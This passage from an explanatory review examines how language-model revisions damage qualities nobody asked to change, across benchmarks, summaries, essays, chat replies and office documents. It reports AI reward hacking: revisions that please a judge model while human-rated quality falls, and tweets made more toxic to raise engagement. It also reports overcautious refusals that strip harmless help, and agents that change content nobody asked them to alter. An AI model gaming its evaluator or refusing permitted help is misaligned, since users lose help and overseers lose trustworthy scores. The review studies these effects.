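| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

Checking only the listed faults would have missed all the new faults counted in the last column. Claude Sonnet had the highest share of flawless questions and also the highest share with new faults. These two shares add up to 100%, so almost every rewrite that still had a fault had at least one that was not in the draft.

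Some of the new faults could be mistakes by the judges. The best single judge agreed with human labels on 82% of the rule checks for questions of this kind. Each question is checked against 19 rules, so if the judges wrongly reported a new fault in 3% of checks, and these mistakes were independent, about 44% of unchanged questions would appear to have at least one new fault. Running the judges twice on the same unchanged questions would show how much of the 56% to 68% is real.

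Balepur and colleagues also compared two test collections with their revised versions. In MMLU-Pro, the revised version of MMLU, language models wrote new wrong options to make the questions harder. The average accuracy of ten models fell from 79% to 63%, as intended. But the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%.

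One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but the revision added "does not change" as a wrong option. A model that picks the new option is correct but loses the point. The revision was meant to lower accuracy, so this error makes it look more successful.

In GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, 4% of questions have several correct answers, down from 18%, but 79% have grammatical mismatches between question and options, up from 68%. This is not necessarily a collateral regression, because GoldenSwag was made by automatically filtering out bad questions, and the ones that remained may have had more grammatical faults from the start.

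### Checking only the criticised quality

Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report a much lower rate of damage in *CriticGen*, but they checked fewer qualities of each revised answer. Their system first writes an average of 8.4 grading criteria for each answer to a reasoning problem. These might cover the calculations, the clarity of the explanation and whether the conclusion follows from the steps. For each criterion, the system scores the answer from 0 to 5, explains the score, suggests an edit and writes a revised answer. GPT-5 then scores the old and new answers on that criterion alone.

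By this measure, 73.17% of the answers improved, 20.11% stayed the same and 6.72% got worse, so the paper reports a "non-degradation rate" of 93.28%. But when the criterion is clarity, a revision that explains each step better can count as an improvement even if it gets a number wrong. The 6.72% measures how often a revision worsened the quality it was meant to improve, not how often it worsened any of the other seven or so.

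The figure is therefore not comparable with the 56% to 68% from *BenchMarker*, which counts a new fault under any of 19 rules. Du and colleagues could find out how much they missed fairly easily, because the system has already written the other criteria for each answer. A different judge would also help, because GPT-5 wrote the revised answers the system learned from and may favour revisions that resemble its own.

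### One overall rating from experts

Human experts can notice damage that isn't on a checklist, but a single overall rating doesn't show what they noticed. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, collected such ratings for short business reports. Finance professionals first compared three model-written answers to a question about a company, chose the best and wrote brief critiques. A language model then made two separate revisions of the winning answer. For one it followed the critiques, and for the other it saw only which answer had won and had to infer what could be better.

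A hundred other professionals rated the original and both revisions of the 50 questions on which the first group had agreed most. They scored each version from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which.

| Version | Average rating | Questions on which it rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised from critiques | 7.33 | 22 |
| Revised from votes | 7.29 | 10 |

An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance, gave p = 0.0001. After a correction for multiple comparisons, both revisions were rated significantly better than the original (p ≤ 0.0012), but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.70). The test assumes that the 500 sets of ratings are independent, but each participant supplied about five of them and each question received about ten, so the true p-values are probably higher. Both revisions still have better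 average ratings than the original.

The original remained the best version on 18 of the 50 questions. Originals first rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, while some of the weakest gained as much as 4. Ling and colleagues blame the losses on needless restructuring, which made good answers less specific.

Chance must explain part of this pattern. Each question had only about ten raters, so an original with a very high average was probably helped by luck, and an equally good revision would tend to score lower. The reverse applies to the weakest originals. The damage is therefore smaller than 2.2 points. Even so, strong drafts have less to gain from revision, and the researchers sensibly suggest revising only drafts below some threshold.

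The prompt for critique-based revision required the model to keep everything the experts had praised, and the prompts for both critique-based and vote-based revision limited changes in length to 20%. The model didn't always comply. In one vote-based revision, it cut an answer from 1,643 words to 478. The researchers count this as a success because the original had digressed, but an overall rating can't show whether the revision also lost useful facts.

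It also would not reliably expose a new factual error. The raters saw the versions side by side, and the researchers warn that this may draw attention to headings and tables and away from the content. They also warn that the revising model could invent facts, and advise against relying on the method where exact figures matter unless someone checks the figures separately.

### Average, minimum or no losses

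Someone with separate ratings still has to decide whether to keep the revision. They could keep it if the average rises, if the lowest score rises, or only if no score falls. The table applies these rules to the *ReFeed* results. An asterisk again marks a significant change.

| Revision | Average | Lowest score | Qualities that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness only | 66.9 → 69.1: keep | 46.4 → 44.2: reject | faithfulness, completeness*: reject |
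| Faithfulness only | 66.9 → 69.0: keep | 46.4 → 45.9: reject | completeness: reject |
| Completeness only | 66.9 → 73.8: keep | 46.4 → 62.0: keep | none: keep |
| DCR | 66.9 → 66.9: no gain | 46.4 → 42.8: reject | completeness*: reject |
| ACUEval | 66.9 → 68.8: keep | 46.4 → 43.8: reject | completeness*: reject |
| ReFeed | 66.9 → 75.3: keep | 46.4 → 60.0: keep | none: keep |
| In sequence, fresh conversations (graded with Llama-3.1-70B) | 64.4 → 67.4: keep | 43.4 → 48.3: keep | faithfulness*: reject |

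In an average, a large enough gain on one quality can offset any loss on another, for instance when a chat reply becomes safer but less helpful. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model revised the instructions for an agent that reviews papers, using ten grading criteria. The agent's overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but the share of its reviews that were concise enough fell from 100% to 50%.

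Some systems choose between versions by their lowest score, which seems safer but can still allow a regression. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a summarising system that rates each version from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. If no version reaches the required standard, the system returns the one whose lowest rating is highest. The first draft is among the candidates, which gives some protection against harmful revisions. But a draft with 5 for accuracy and 2 for coverage would lose to a revision with 3 for both, so the system could give up two points of accuracy to gain one of coverage.

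In the *ReFeed* results, completeness was always the lowest score, so the minimum rule in effect checks only completeness. In the last row of the table, that grader's scores for faithfulness fell from 75.2 to 72.7, a significant loss, while both the average and the lowest score rose. Only the rule against any loss would reject the revision. However, faithfulness rose slightly in the same experiment when GPT-4o was the grader, so even the strictest rule depends on the quality of the ratings.

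Noise also makes the strict rule reject too many revisions. Suppose a revision changes none of three qualities, but each new rating is equally likely to come out slightly higher or slightly lower than the old one. The chance that at least one rating falls is then seven in eight. A sensible version of the rule would ignore drops within the normal variation between ratings. If it counted only significant losses, for example, it would allow the revision for faithfulness alone, which lowered completeness by half a point.

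Another compromise is to set a minimum for the qualities that matter most. *PReMISE* (2026) does this when revising the criteria that model judges use for grading. It looks for wording that makes a judge harder to fool, but considers only candidates that stay above a set level of reliability. If none does, it keeps the old wording. An editor of news summaries might similarly refuse any loss of faithfulness but accept a slightly less concise summary to include important facts.

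Any of these rules works better on individual texts than on averages over a whole test set. ReFeed's averages could have risen even if many summaries lost a key fact, as long as more gained one. The researchers applied a rule to individual summaries only when selecting training examples, which had to improve on every quality. Deleting the second sentence of the bridge summary raises its average from 83% to 87% and its lowest score from 50% to 60%, so only the rule against losses would keep the cost and length of the repairs in the summary.

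## Essays and chat replies: changes in meaning, voice and helpfulness

Only the author can say what an essay should mean, whereas anyone can check a summary against its source. One student concluded an essay on self-driving cars by arguing that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", America was perhaps not ready for them. When asked to revise the text for grammar, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion. The new sentence is grammatical, but the reason it gives now supports the opposite conclusion.

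*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of 86 essays for or against self-driving cars. University students wrote most of the essays, all of which predate ChatGPT. Each writer had revised their essay after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the ideas.

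When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronoun use by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. They also added more emotional words, both positive and negative. The human writers typically changed each of these by less than 5%.

The researchers measured changes in meaning using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They plotted these on a two-dimensional map and measured how far the essays moved. Human revisions moved the essays a little in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The table shows how far the essays shifted for two of the models.

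| Instruction | Expert feedback | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | no | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| "Minimal" edit | no | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| "Minimal" edit | yes | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expand the ideas | yes | 0.354 | 0.383 |

A "minimal" edit changed the essays almost as much as an expansion did. But the researchers' prompt, given in the appendix, told the models to "rewrite" the essay and keep to a similar word count. It did not tell them to make few changes, so it is a poor test of whether they can.

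The grammar edits are a better test. Abdulhai and colleagues report that models altered the meaning significantly even when asked only for grammar edits, but those models also had the expert feedback, much of which was about content. A model told to revise for grammar and also told that the essay lacks a rebuttal has conflicting instructions. Measured with a different embedding program, grammar edits without the feedback moved the essays only slightly, by 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. Adding the feedback roughly tripled the shift, to 0.033 and 0.042.

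A small average shift doesn't rule out serious damage, since Claude reversed a comparison while using nearly the same words as the original. The researchers write that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples without counting the cases.

### Which changes did the feedback require?

Sometimes a large change is wanted. Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022), who collected the essays for *ArgRewrite V.2*, print a sample of the feedback. It includes praise for supporting claims with evidence and staying on topic, followed by requests for a clearer stance, a more consistent order of ideas and a rebuttal of the other side. No writer could follow this advice without changing the content, and the second drafts were about 10% longer than the first.

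Suppose a student received this feedback on an essay that Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce in full. The essay opens with an accident in which friends of the student's roommate hit a tree, then considers the pros and cons of self-driving cars and ends with the student wary of them. The table sorts some of the changes GPT-5 mini made in its general revision.

| Change | Does the feedback call for it? | Verdict |
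|---|---|---|
| states a position in the first paragraph | yes | wanted |
| ends by supporting careful further development of the cars | it calls for a clear stance, but not this one | only the author can say |
| turns the "slippery" road into an "icy" one | no | invented detail |
| blames the accident partly on "impaired driving judgment" | no | invented accusation |

In their own second draft, the student argues that society should not popularise self-driving cars. The model's revision takes a different side, but the first draft was ambivalent and gave the model no way to predict which side the student would choose. The last two changes are clearer cases of damage, because the draft contains nothing about ice or who was to blame.

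The student's revision is a useful comparison because it shows how much change the same feedback can produce. But students may ignore good advice or change their minds between drafts, so a model that follows the feedback more thoroughly can look as if it had over-edited.

Classifying each edit would be more informative. Trained annotators did this for the human revisions, labelling each edit as a surface change, such as spelling or word choice, or a content change, such as a new claim or piece of evidence. If the models' revisions were labelled the same way, a researcher could count the content changes that match no point in the feedback. The praise in the feedback is useful too, because it identifies what the reviser should preserve. Removing evidence that the expert called sound, for example, would count as damage.

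Grammar correction allows a stricter comparison, because experts can mark the fewest changes needed to make a text correct. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) uses such corrections of language learners' writing alongside edits by GPT-4o mini. It notes that models asked to correct grammar routinely mix necessary fixes with optional changes for fluency.

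### Losing the author's voice

A revision can keep every claim and still stop sounding like its author. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had three models rewrite 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and recorded oral histories. Without criticising the story, each prompt asked the model to improve it while preserving its meaning, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

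Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, including contractions, pronouns, commas and variety of vocabulary. The table gives the average size of the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a feature varies. By convention, a change of 0.8 or more is large.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve and preserve voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
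| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed every feature in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. For example, one of GPT-5.4's versions changed "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken".

Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the average change by 32%. The request reduced additions, such as extra emotional words, more than removals. The models still removed first-person pronouns and common words such as "the" and "of" almost as much as they did without it. GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected on contractions, using slightly more than the original texts had.

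Van Nuenen had a program try to match each "improved" story to its original by style alone. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. No readers judged whether the rewritten stories still sounded like their authors. The paper also doesn't show how well the program can match two texts by the same person, so some of the failed matches may be due to the program rather than the rewriting.

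Van Nuenen concludes that the models changed the form of the stories much more than their content, because the embeddings of originals and rewrites were very similar (0.84 to 0.90, against 0.22 for unrelated texts). Abdulhai and colleagues used an embedding program from the same family but concluded that models change the meaning. Embeddings can't show which conclusion is right, because they reflect style as well as content and can miss a reversed claim. Van Nuenen's other measurements suggest that some meaning did change. The rewritten stories had fewer words such as "because" and more phrases such as "looking back", so the narrators explained less and seemed to have come to terms with more.

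Writers may not object to such changes, even when they notice them. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Those who let the model write much of their essay found it less creative and less in their own voice than people without a model found theirs, but they were about as satisfied. They had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have cared less about their voice from the start. Still, asking only about satisfaction would have missed the loss of creativity and voice.

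### Safer replies that help less

Chat replies have their own version of this problem, and one of the best-known uses of critique and revision shows it clearly. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to make a chat model less harmful without collecting human judgements about harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and took it through these steps:

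1. The model answered a message that someone had written to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user asks for help to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers asked the model to criticise its reply according to a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16. The model objected that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They asked it to rewrite the reply to remove the harmful content. The new reply advises against hacking.
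4. They repeated the criticism and rewriting, for four revisions in all, and then trained a new model on the results.

Three other models, trained on human comparisons of replies, scored each version. One scored harmlessness, one scored helpfulness, and one, trained on both kinds of comparison, gave a combined score. With each revision, harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell. The combined score also rose every time, which hid the fall in helpfulness.

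The first revision removed most of the harm. When the researchers read the replies, the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. They also warn that the scoring models are less reliable at high scores. Some criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, but the revised replies were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a revision without first asking for a criticism worked about as well.

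Bai and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful replies into the training data to limit the loss of helpfulness. The resulting model was still less helpful than the one they started from. A second stage of training, in which a model compared pairs of replies, made it more harmless without making it much less helpful.

### When a loss is intended

When someone asks how to break into a network, a revision that removes the instructions should score lower on helpfulness. Removing them is not a collateral regression, because they were never a sound part of the draft. But a reviser can also remove harmless help along with them, and the helpfulness score falls in both cases.

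Suppose a user's wifi fails every evening, and they ask how to fix it and how to get into the neighbour's network in the meantime. The draft answers both questions. One revision refuses the whole request. Another explains how to fix the wifi, declines to help with the break-in and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. The user would find both revisions less helpful than the draft, but only the first removes advice worth keeping, namely how to fix the wifi.

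OpenAI later used a score that can tell these revisions apart. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe how the company trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two ratings between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply also counts as helpful if it explains a refusal well or offers a safe alternative. The ratings below are invented for the wifi example.

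| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: answers both questions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Fixes the wifi, declines the break-in | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The draft gets no credit for its dangerous help, and the needless refusal gets very little. But the formula is less strict than the stated aim of being as helpful as possible within the safety rules. A fully helpful reply with a minor violation, rated 0.8 for safety, would score 0.8, more than the 0.7 for a perfectly safe reply rated 0.7 for helpfulness. Someone who never wants to trade safety for helpfulness would have to set a minimum safety rating first, which is one of the ways of combining ratings discussed for summaries.

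Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise similar models, one with this reward and one with the older approach of either complying or refusing. On requests about illegal behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the second's. The reviewers found the first model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second's in 30%. However, automatic grading showed a small fall in safety on openly malicious requests about illegal acts.

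The automatic tests rated helpfulness only for safe replies. Dangerous help therefore couldn't raise a model's average, but the two models' averages cover different sets of replies. The human comparisons avoid this problem. The experiment shows that safer replies need not be less helpful, but it doesn't show how often a revision removes harmless help, because both models wrote their replies from scratch.

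To assess a revised chat reply, a rater could first mark which parts of the draft were allowed, then score how much of their help the revision kept, and rate safety separately. The same approach would work for essays. An applicant who asks for a more formal letter wants fewer contractions, so a rater should not count their removal as a loss, but should still check that the dates and job titles are unchanged.

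### Revising to please a judge

Separate ratings help only if they are accurate. When a model repeatedly revises a text to satisfy a judge, the judge's score can rise without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues tested for it with 23 college application essays written by people in 2019.

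One copy of a model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as judge. It scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. Another copy acted as author and rewrote the essay. Five rounds of this produced a series of six versions of each essay. Three people with a background in the humanities scored each version by the same criteria, and no one saw two versions from the same series.

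With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the raters agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. For depth, detail and style, the raters saw no further gain after the first revision, or saw the essays get worse. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its later versions were rising.

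Pan and colleagues suspect that the judge and the author shared blind spots because they were the same model. Their own results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. They had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each version without access to the earlier ones, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. A copy with the same blind spots should have scored the essays too high as well. The original judge probably gave higher scores partly because it had access to its own advice and the author's attempts to follow it.

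The gap was clear when the judge and author copies saw the same number of earlier versions, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Each of these settings had only 23 essays, so a real gap could have gone undetected. A sensible precaution is to have the draft and the final version scored separately by a judge that took no part in the revision.

That precaution would not help if the score covers only one quality. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) describes a model repeatedly revising tweets to increase engagement. In their summary of the study, Pan and colleagues report that the tweets became more engaging but also more toxic in tests with simulated readers. The engagement score may have been accurate, because offensive posts can attract attention. Only a separate toxicity rating could reveal the damage. Simulated readers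 may react differently from real ones, so the study is better evidence that such a side effect can occur than of how large it would be.

Both studies used models that are long out of date. Newer work suggests that writing is still hard to improve by self-criticism. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes agents that plan experiments, run them and write papers, scoring their own work at each stage and revising it if the score is too low. The table shows how the scores changed with each round of revision by Anthropic's Claude Code.

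| Stage | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 100% | 0% | 0% | +2.1 |
| Experiment | 88% | 8% | 4% | +2.2 |
| Paper | 43% | 34% | 23% | 0.0 |

The agent revised only work it had scored poorly, so chance alone should have raised the scores a little, as with the weakest business reports. The average change of zero for papers is therefore more discouraging. But the agent judged its own revisions, and there are no human ratings of the same drafts to show whether the papers got better or worse.

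Later rounds also brought smaller gains in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), where one model graded a project and another revised it twice. The first revision raised the grade by 13 percentage points on average, and the second by 5. The model whose feedback guided the revisions graded 30 of the 147 projects below their first version at some point, and 16 were still below it at the end.

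## Work documents edited many times

A budget or slide deck for a meeting may go through dozens of edits, each building on the result of the last. In April 2026, Microsoft researchers released DELEGATE-52, which tests how much of a document survives a series of edits like this. They gave 19 models documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The edits in DELEGATE-52 follow instructions, such as splitting or sorting a file, rather than critiques of a flaw. The test therefore measures how well models preserve content during editing in general, not how often fixing a flaw causes a collateral regression. It is still relevant because a reviser acting on a critique must also keep the rest of the document intact. Earlier sections covered content lost in a single repair and chains of requests to change code, while DELEGATE-52 tracks losses in many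 other kinds of documents.

### Edits that undo each other

The test uses pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. A perfect editor ends up with the original document, so a program can measure the damage without a model answer for each edit. Suppose a club keeps this ledger:

```
3 March   hall rent         premises   -400
5 March   membership fees   income      620
5 March   printer ink       supplies    -45
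```

The first instruction is to split the ledger into one file per category and record each entry's original position. The second is to merge the files back into one ledger in the original order. Without the recorded positions, a model could not recover the order of the two entries for 5 March.

| What the model does | Ledger at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|
| carries out both edits correctly | same as the original | full |
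| copies −45 as −54 while splitting | one wrong amount | reduced |
| loses the hall rent while merging | one entry missing | reduced |
| ignores both instructions | same as the original | full |

The last row describes a weakness of the method. To see how much it mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 editing steps. In 93.8% of them, the editing model had attempted all or part of the instruction. But 16.7% of the steps were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

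For each field, the researchers wrote a program that scores a document by dividing it into parts and comparing them with the original. In a recipe, the parts include ingredients and steps. Extra spaces don't lower the score, but a document missing 2 of 10 parts can score at most 0.8.

Suppose a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine, two of them in the wrong quantity, and scores 0.75. The researchers would divide the loss of 0.25 like this:

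- deletion = 1 − 9/10 = 0.10
- corruption = 9/10 − 0.75 = 0.15

By this method, deletion accounted for 22% to 27% of the loss with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but 70% to 73% with the weaker GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano. Corruption is harder to notice than deletion because the document stays about the same length.

The method counts parts without checking which ones they are. If a model drops salt from a recipe and adds pepper, the number of ingredients stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, deletion's share ranged only from 28% for Opus to 43% for GPT-4o. Corruption is the larger problem for the strongest models under both methods, but how much they differ from weaker models depends heavily on the method.

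General similarity measures were a poor substitute for the specialised programs. On documents that kept roughly their original length, GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores (1 would be perfect agreement). A word-matching measure like the one used for LaTeX repairs reached about 0.4. Model judges and embeddings tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

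### Losses over 20 edits

The main experiment put each document through 20 edits, arranged in ten pairs, with a new conversation for each edit. The documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the model also received other files on related topics that it did not need.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
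| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a reported average loss of 25% after 20 edits, with Opus scoring about 73.

These scores are not current. The newest OpenAI model in the test dates from March 2026, and models improved quickly over the period the test covers. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished at only 14.7. Newer models would probably preserve more, but we can't tell how much more from the April results.

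Most of the loss came in sudden drops, so the slow, steady decline in the averages is not typical of individual documents. The researchers counted a critical failure whenever one pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. Over 20 edits, this happened in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 50% of Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. These failures caused 81% to 86% of the models' total losses.

Across all its runs, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26.4 points to critical failures. Only 55% of the runs had any, so those runs must have lost about 48 points each on average. A person who handed over a single document was therefore likely to get it back either nearly intact or badly damaged.

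### Why early scores can mislead

Rare, severe failures are unlikely to show up in a short test. After two edits, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had each failed critically in 14.9% of runs. After 20 edits, Grok 4 had failed critically in 61.1% of runs and GPT-5 in 71.5%.

Some conditions also matter more as the edits accumulate. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on shorter and longer versions of documents from five fields:

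| Document length | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 6,000 tokens | 98.7 | 72.3 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

After two edits, the 6,000-token documents were in slightly better condition than the shortest ones, but after 20 they had lost about three times as much as the shortest ones. The effect of unneeded files also grew with more edits. Removing them raised GPT-5.2's score by 0.7 points after two edits and by 8.4 after 20.

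Projecting the first loss forward doesn't predict the final score either. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the content in every pair of edits, it would have finished with a score of 56, but it scored 71.5. One likely reason is that each document came with only five to ten different pairs, so most chains repeated some of them. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 went through the same pair ten times, and its score fell only from 94.0 to 87.1. With varied edits to the same documents, it fell from 94.7 to 66.9, because new kinds of edits bring new kinds of errors.

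Losses slowed but continued in longer chains. When the researchers extended the chains to 100 edits by repeating the same instructions, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60.

### Python files and editing tools

Programs survived much better than most other documents. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to discussion of the original results, reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python files. In tests of single pairs of edits, GPT-5.2 scored 97.3 on scientific and engineering documents but 89.9 on everyday ones such as recipes. Repetitive, highly structured files generally did better than ordinary prose, though these differences were small. Models may also handle code well because developers can train them on tasks that tests grade automatically.

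The researchers then gave four OpenAI models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python programs. The models could take several steps before finishing an edit. All four did worse with these tools than when they wrote out the edited document directly.

| Model | After 20 edits, without tools | After 20 edits, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
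| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

This result is weak evidence about the best editing tools, because the writing tool replaced the whole file. A model that used it had to reproduce every sentence that was meant to stay. A model could avoid this by writing a Python program to make the change, but GPT-5.4 made only 45% of its edits entirely with such programs.

Common coding tools instead change only part of a file, like LaTeX tools that replace only a few lines, so the rest of the text stays as it was. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Claude's editing tool searches for a passage and replaces it, while OpenAI's Codex applies patches. Results also depend on how well the model suits the tool. Willison's post describes how Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 made malformed calls to another program's editing tool, a problem that older Claude models did not have. One suggested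 explanation is that Anthropic had trained the newer models specifically to use its own tool.

Microsoft likewise warns that the simple tools in the experiment don't represent commercial systems, which may add checks and specialised software. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long series of edits with little human checking, not as a measure of overall ability, completed tasks or satisfied users. It also rejects the conclusion that AI has no practical value at work. These limits on what the test can show are reasonable, but the note gives no measurements of how much the extra checks help, so it doesn't test its own claim that current products can reduce the damage.

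### Required updates and protected content

DELEGATE-52 measures preservation but not whether an edit did what the user wanted. In September, *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) introduced OfficeEditBench, which checks both. It contains 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Each task has a list of updates the agent must make and a list of content it must protect. An output passes only if it meets every requirement.

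Some of the requests point out an error, as a critique does. In one, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January 2024 as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. The agent must correct the workbook and a related presentation. The table shows two ways to get this wrong.

| Part of the files | Required result | Agent edits only the workbook | Agent edits too much |
|---|---|---|---|
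| Total in the workbook | corrected | corrected | corrected |
| Chart in the presentation | corrected | **old figure** | corrected |
| Related conclusions | corrected | **old figure** | corrected |
| Original source records | unchanged | unchanged | **rewritten** |
| Other states and months | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Measuring only how much stayed the same would favour the first agent, even though its workbook and presentation now contradict each other. Checking only the total and everything based on it would miss the second agent's damage to the source records.

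Wu and Wu scored one selected output per task from each of three products: WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex. Each hard task involves a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document, which are often very large.

| Tasks | WorkBuddy passed | Doubao passed | Codex passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| 70 medium | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| 50 hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 230 of the 510 outputs passed (45%), but none of the 150 for the hard tasks did. The figures are not a fair ranking of the products, because some outputs were selected after retries or corrections, and the researchers could not confirm that all three products had the same resources.

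Codex's results on the easy tasks are the clearest example of what a target test misses. It made the required change in all 50 but failed eight because, in each, a worksheet called "Lists" that was hidden in the original file was visible in the edited one. The workbook may still be usable, but someone may have hidden the sheet for a reason, and nobody had asked for it to appear.

The medium tasks also separate the two kinds of failure. Codex made every required update in 49 of its 70 outputs, and five of those (10%) failed a check on protected content. For WorkBuddy, the figure was eight out of 45 (18%). WorkBuddy failed 33 medium tasks altogether:

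| Reason for failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Required updates only | 11 |
| Protected content only | 8 |
| Both | 14 |

On the hard tasks, no output met all the requirements for updates, so damage to protected content was not the only obstacle. But damage seems to have been common there too, since 128 of the 145 complete sets of files the products delivered failed a check on text that should have stayed the same. The checks don't show how serious each change was.

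Partial scores make the results look better but can hide these problems. On easy tasks, outputs that the researchers deliberately built with a correct edit and an unrelated change still averaged 90 out of 100. On most hard tasks, returning the files unchanged would earn 20 points because all the protected content would survive.

### How a correct number can lose its formula

In one of the medium tasks, WorkBuddy's output displayed the right values but failed two checks on its formulas. The person who operated the product reported that WorkBuddy had replaced an `AVERAGE` formula with a fixed number. The automatic checks show that the result no longer updated when the source data changed, but they don't record how this happened.

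Suppose three cells contain 10, 20 and 30, and a fourth calculates their average. An agent replaces the formula with its result. Nothing looks wrong until somebody corrects the third cell to 60:

| | Third cell | Average with the formula | Average as a fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the edit | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| After the later correction | 60 | 30 | 20 |

Both versions would pass a check that compared only the visible numbers just after the edit. The useful regression test is to change a source cell and see whether the average changes too.

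*DocOps* (2026), another benchmark for document agents, also reports damage to formulas, styles and protected content. The most common failure was accepting a document because it looked right, without checking that its formulas and other functional parts still worked. Agents also lost track of details such as hidden sheets and slide order during longer series of edits.

OfficeEditBench's automatic checks sometimes reject correct work. In one task, the checker rejected the exact value Codex put into a chart, 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, because it differed by 23 megawatt-hours from the reference answer, which was rounded to 20.0755 million. In another, it rejected notes for lacking one expected phrase, even though they clearly excluded four cancelled flights. No independent reviewers have judged the outputs, so the share acceptable to a human user could be higher than 45%.

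### When leaving everything else alone is wrong

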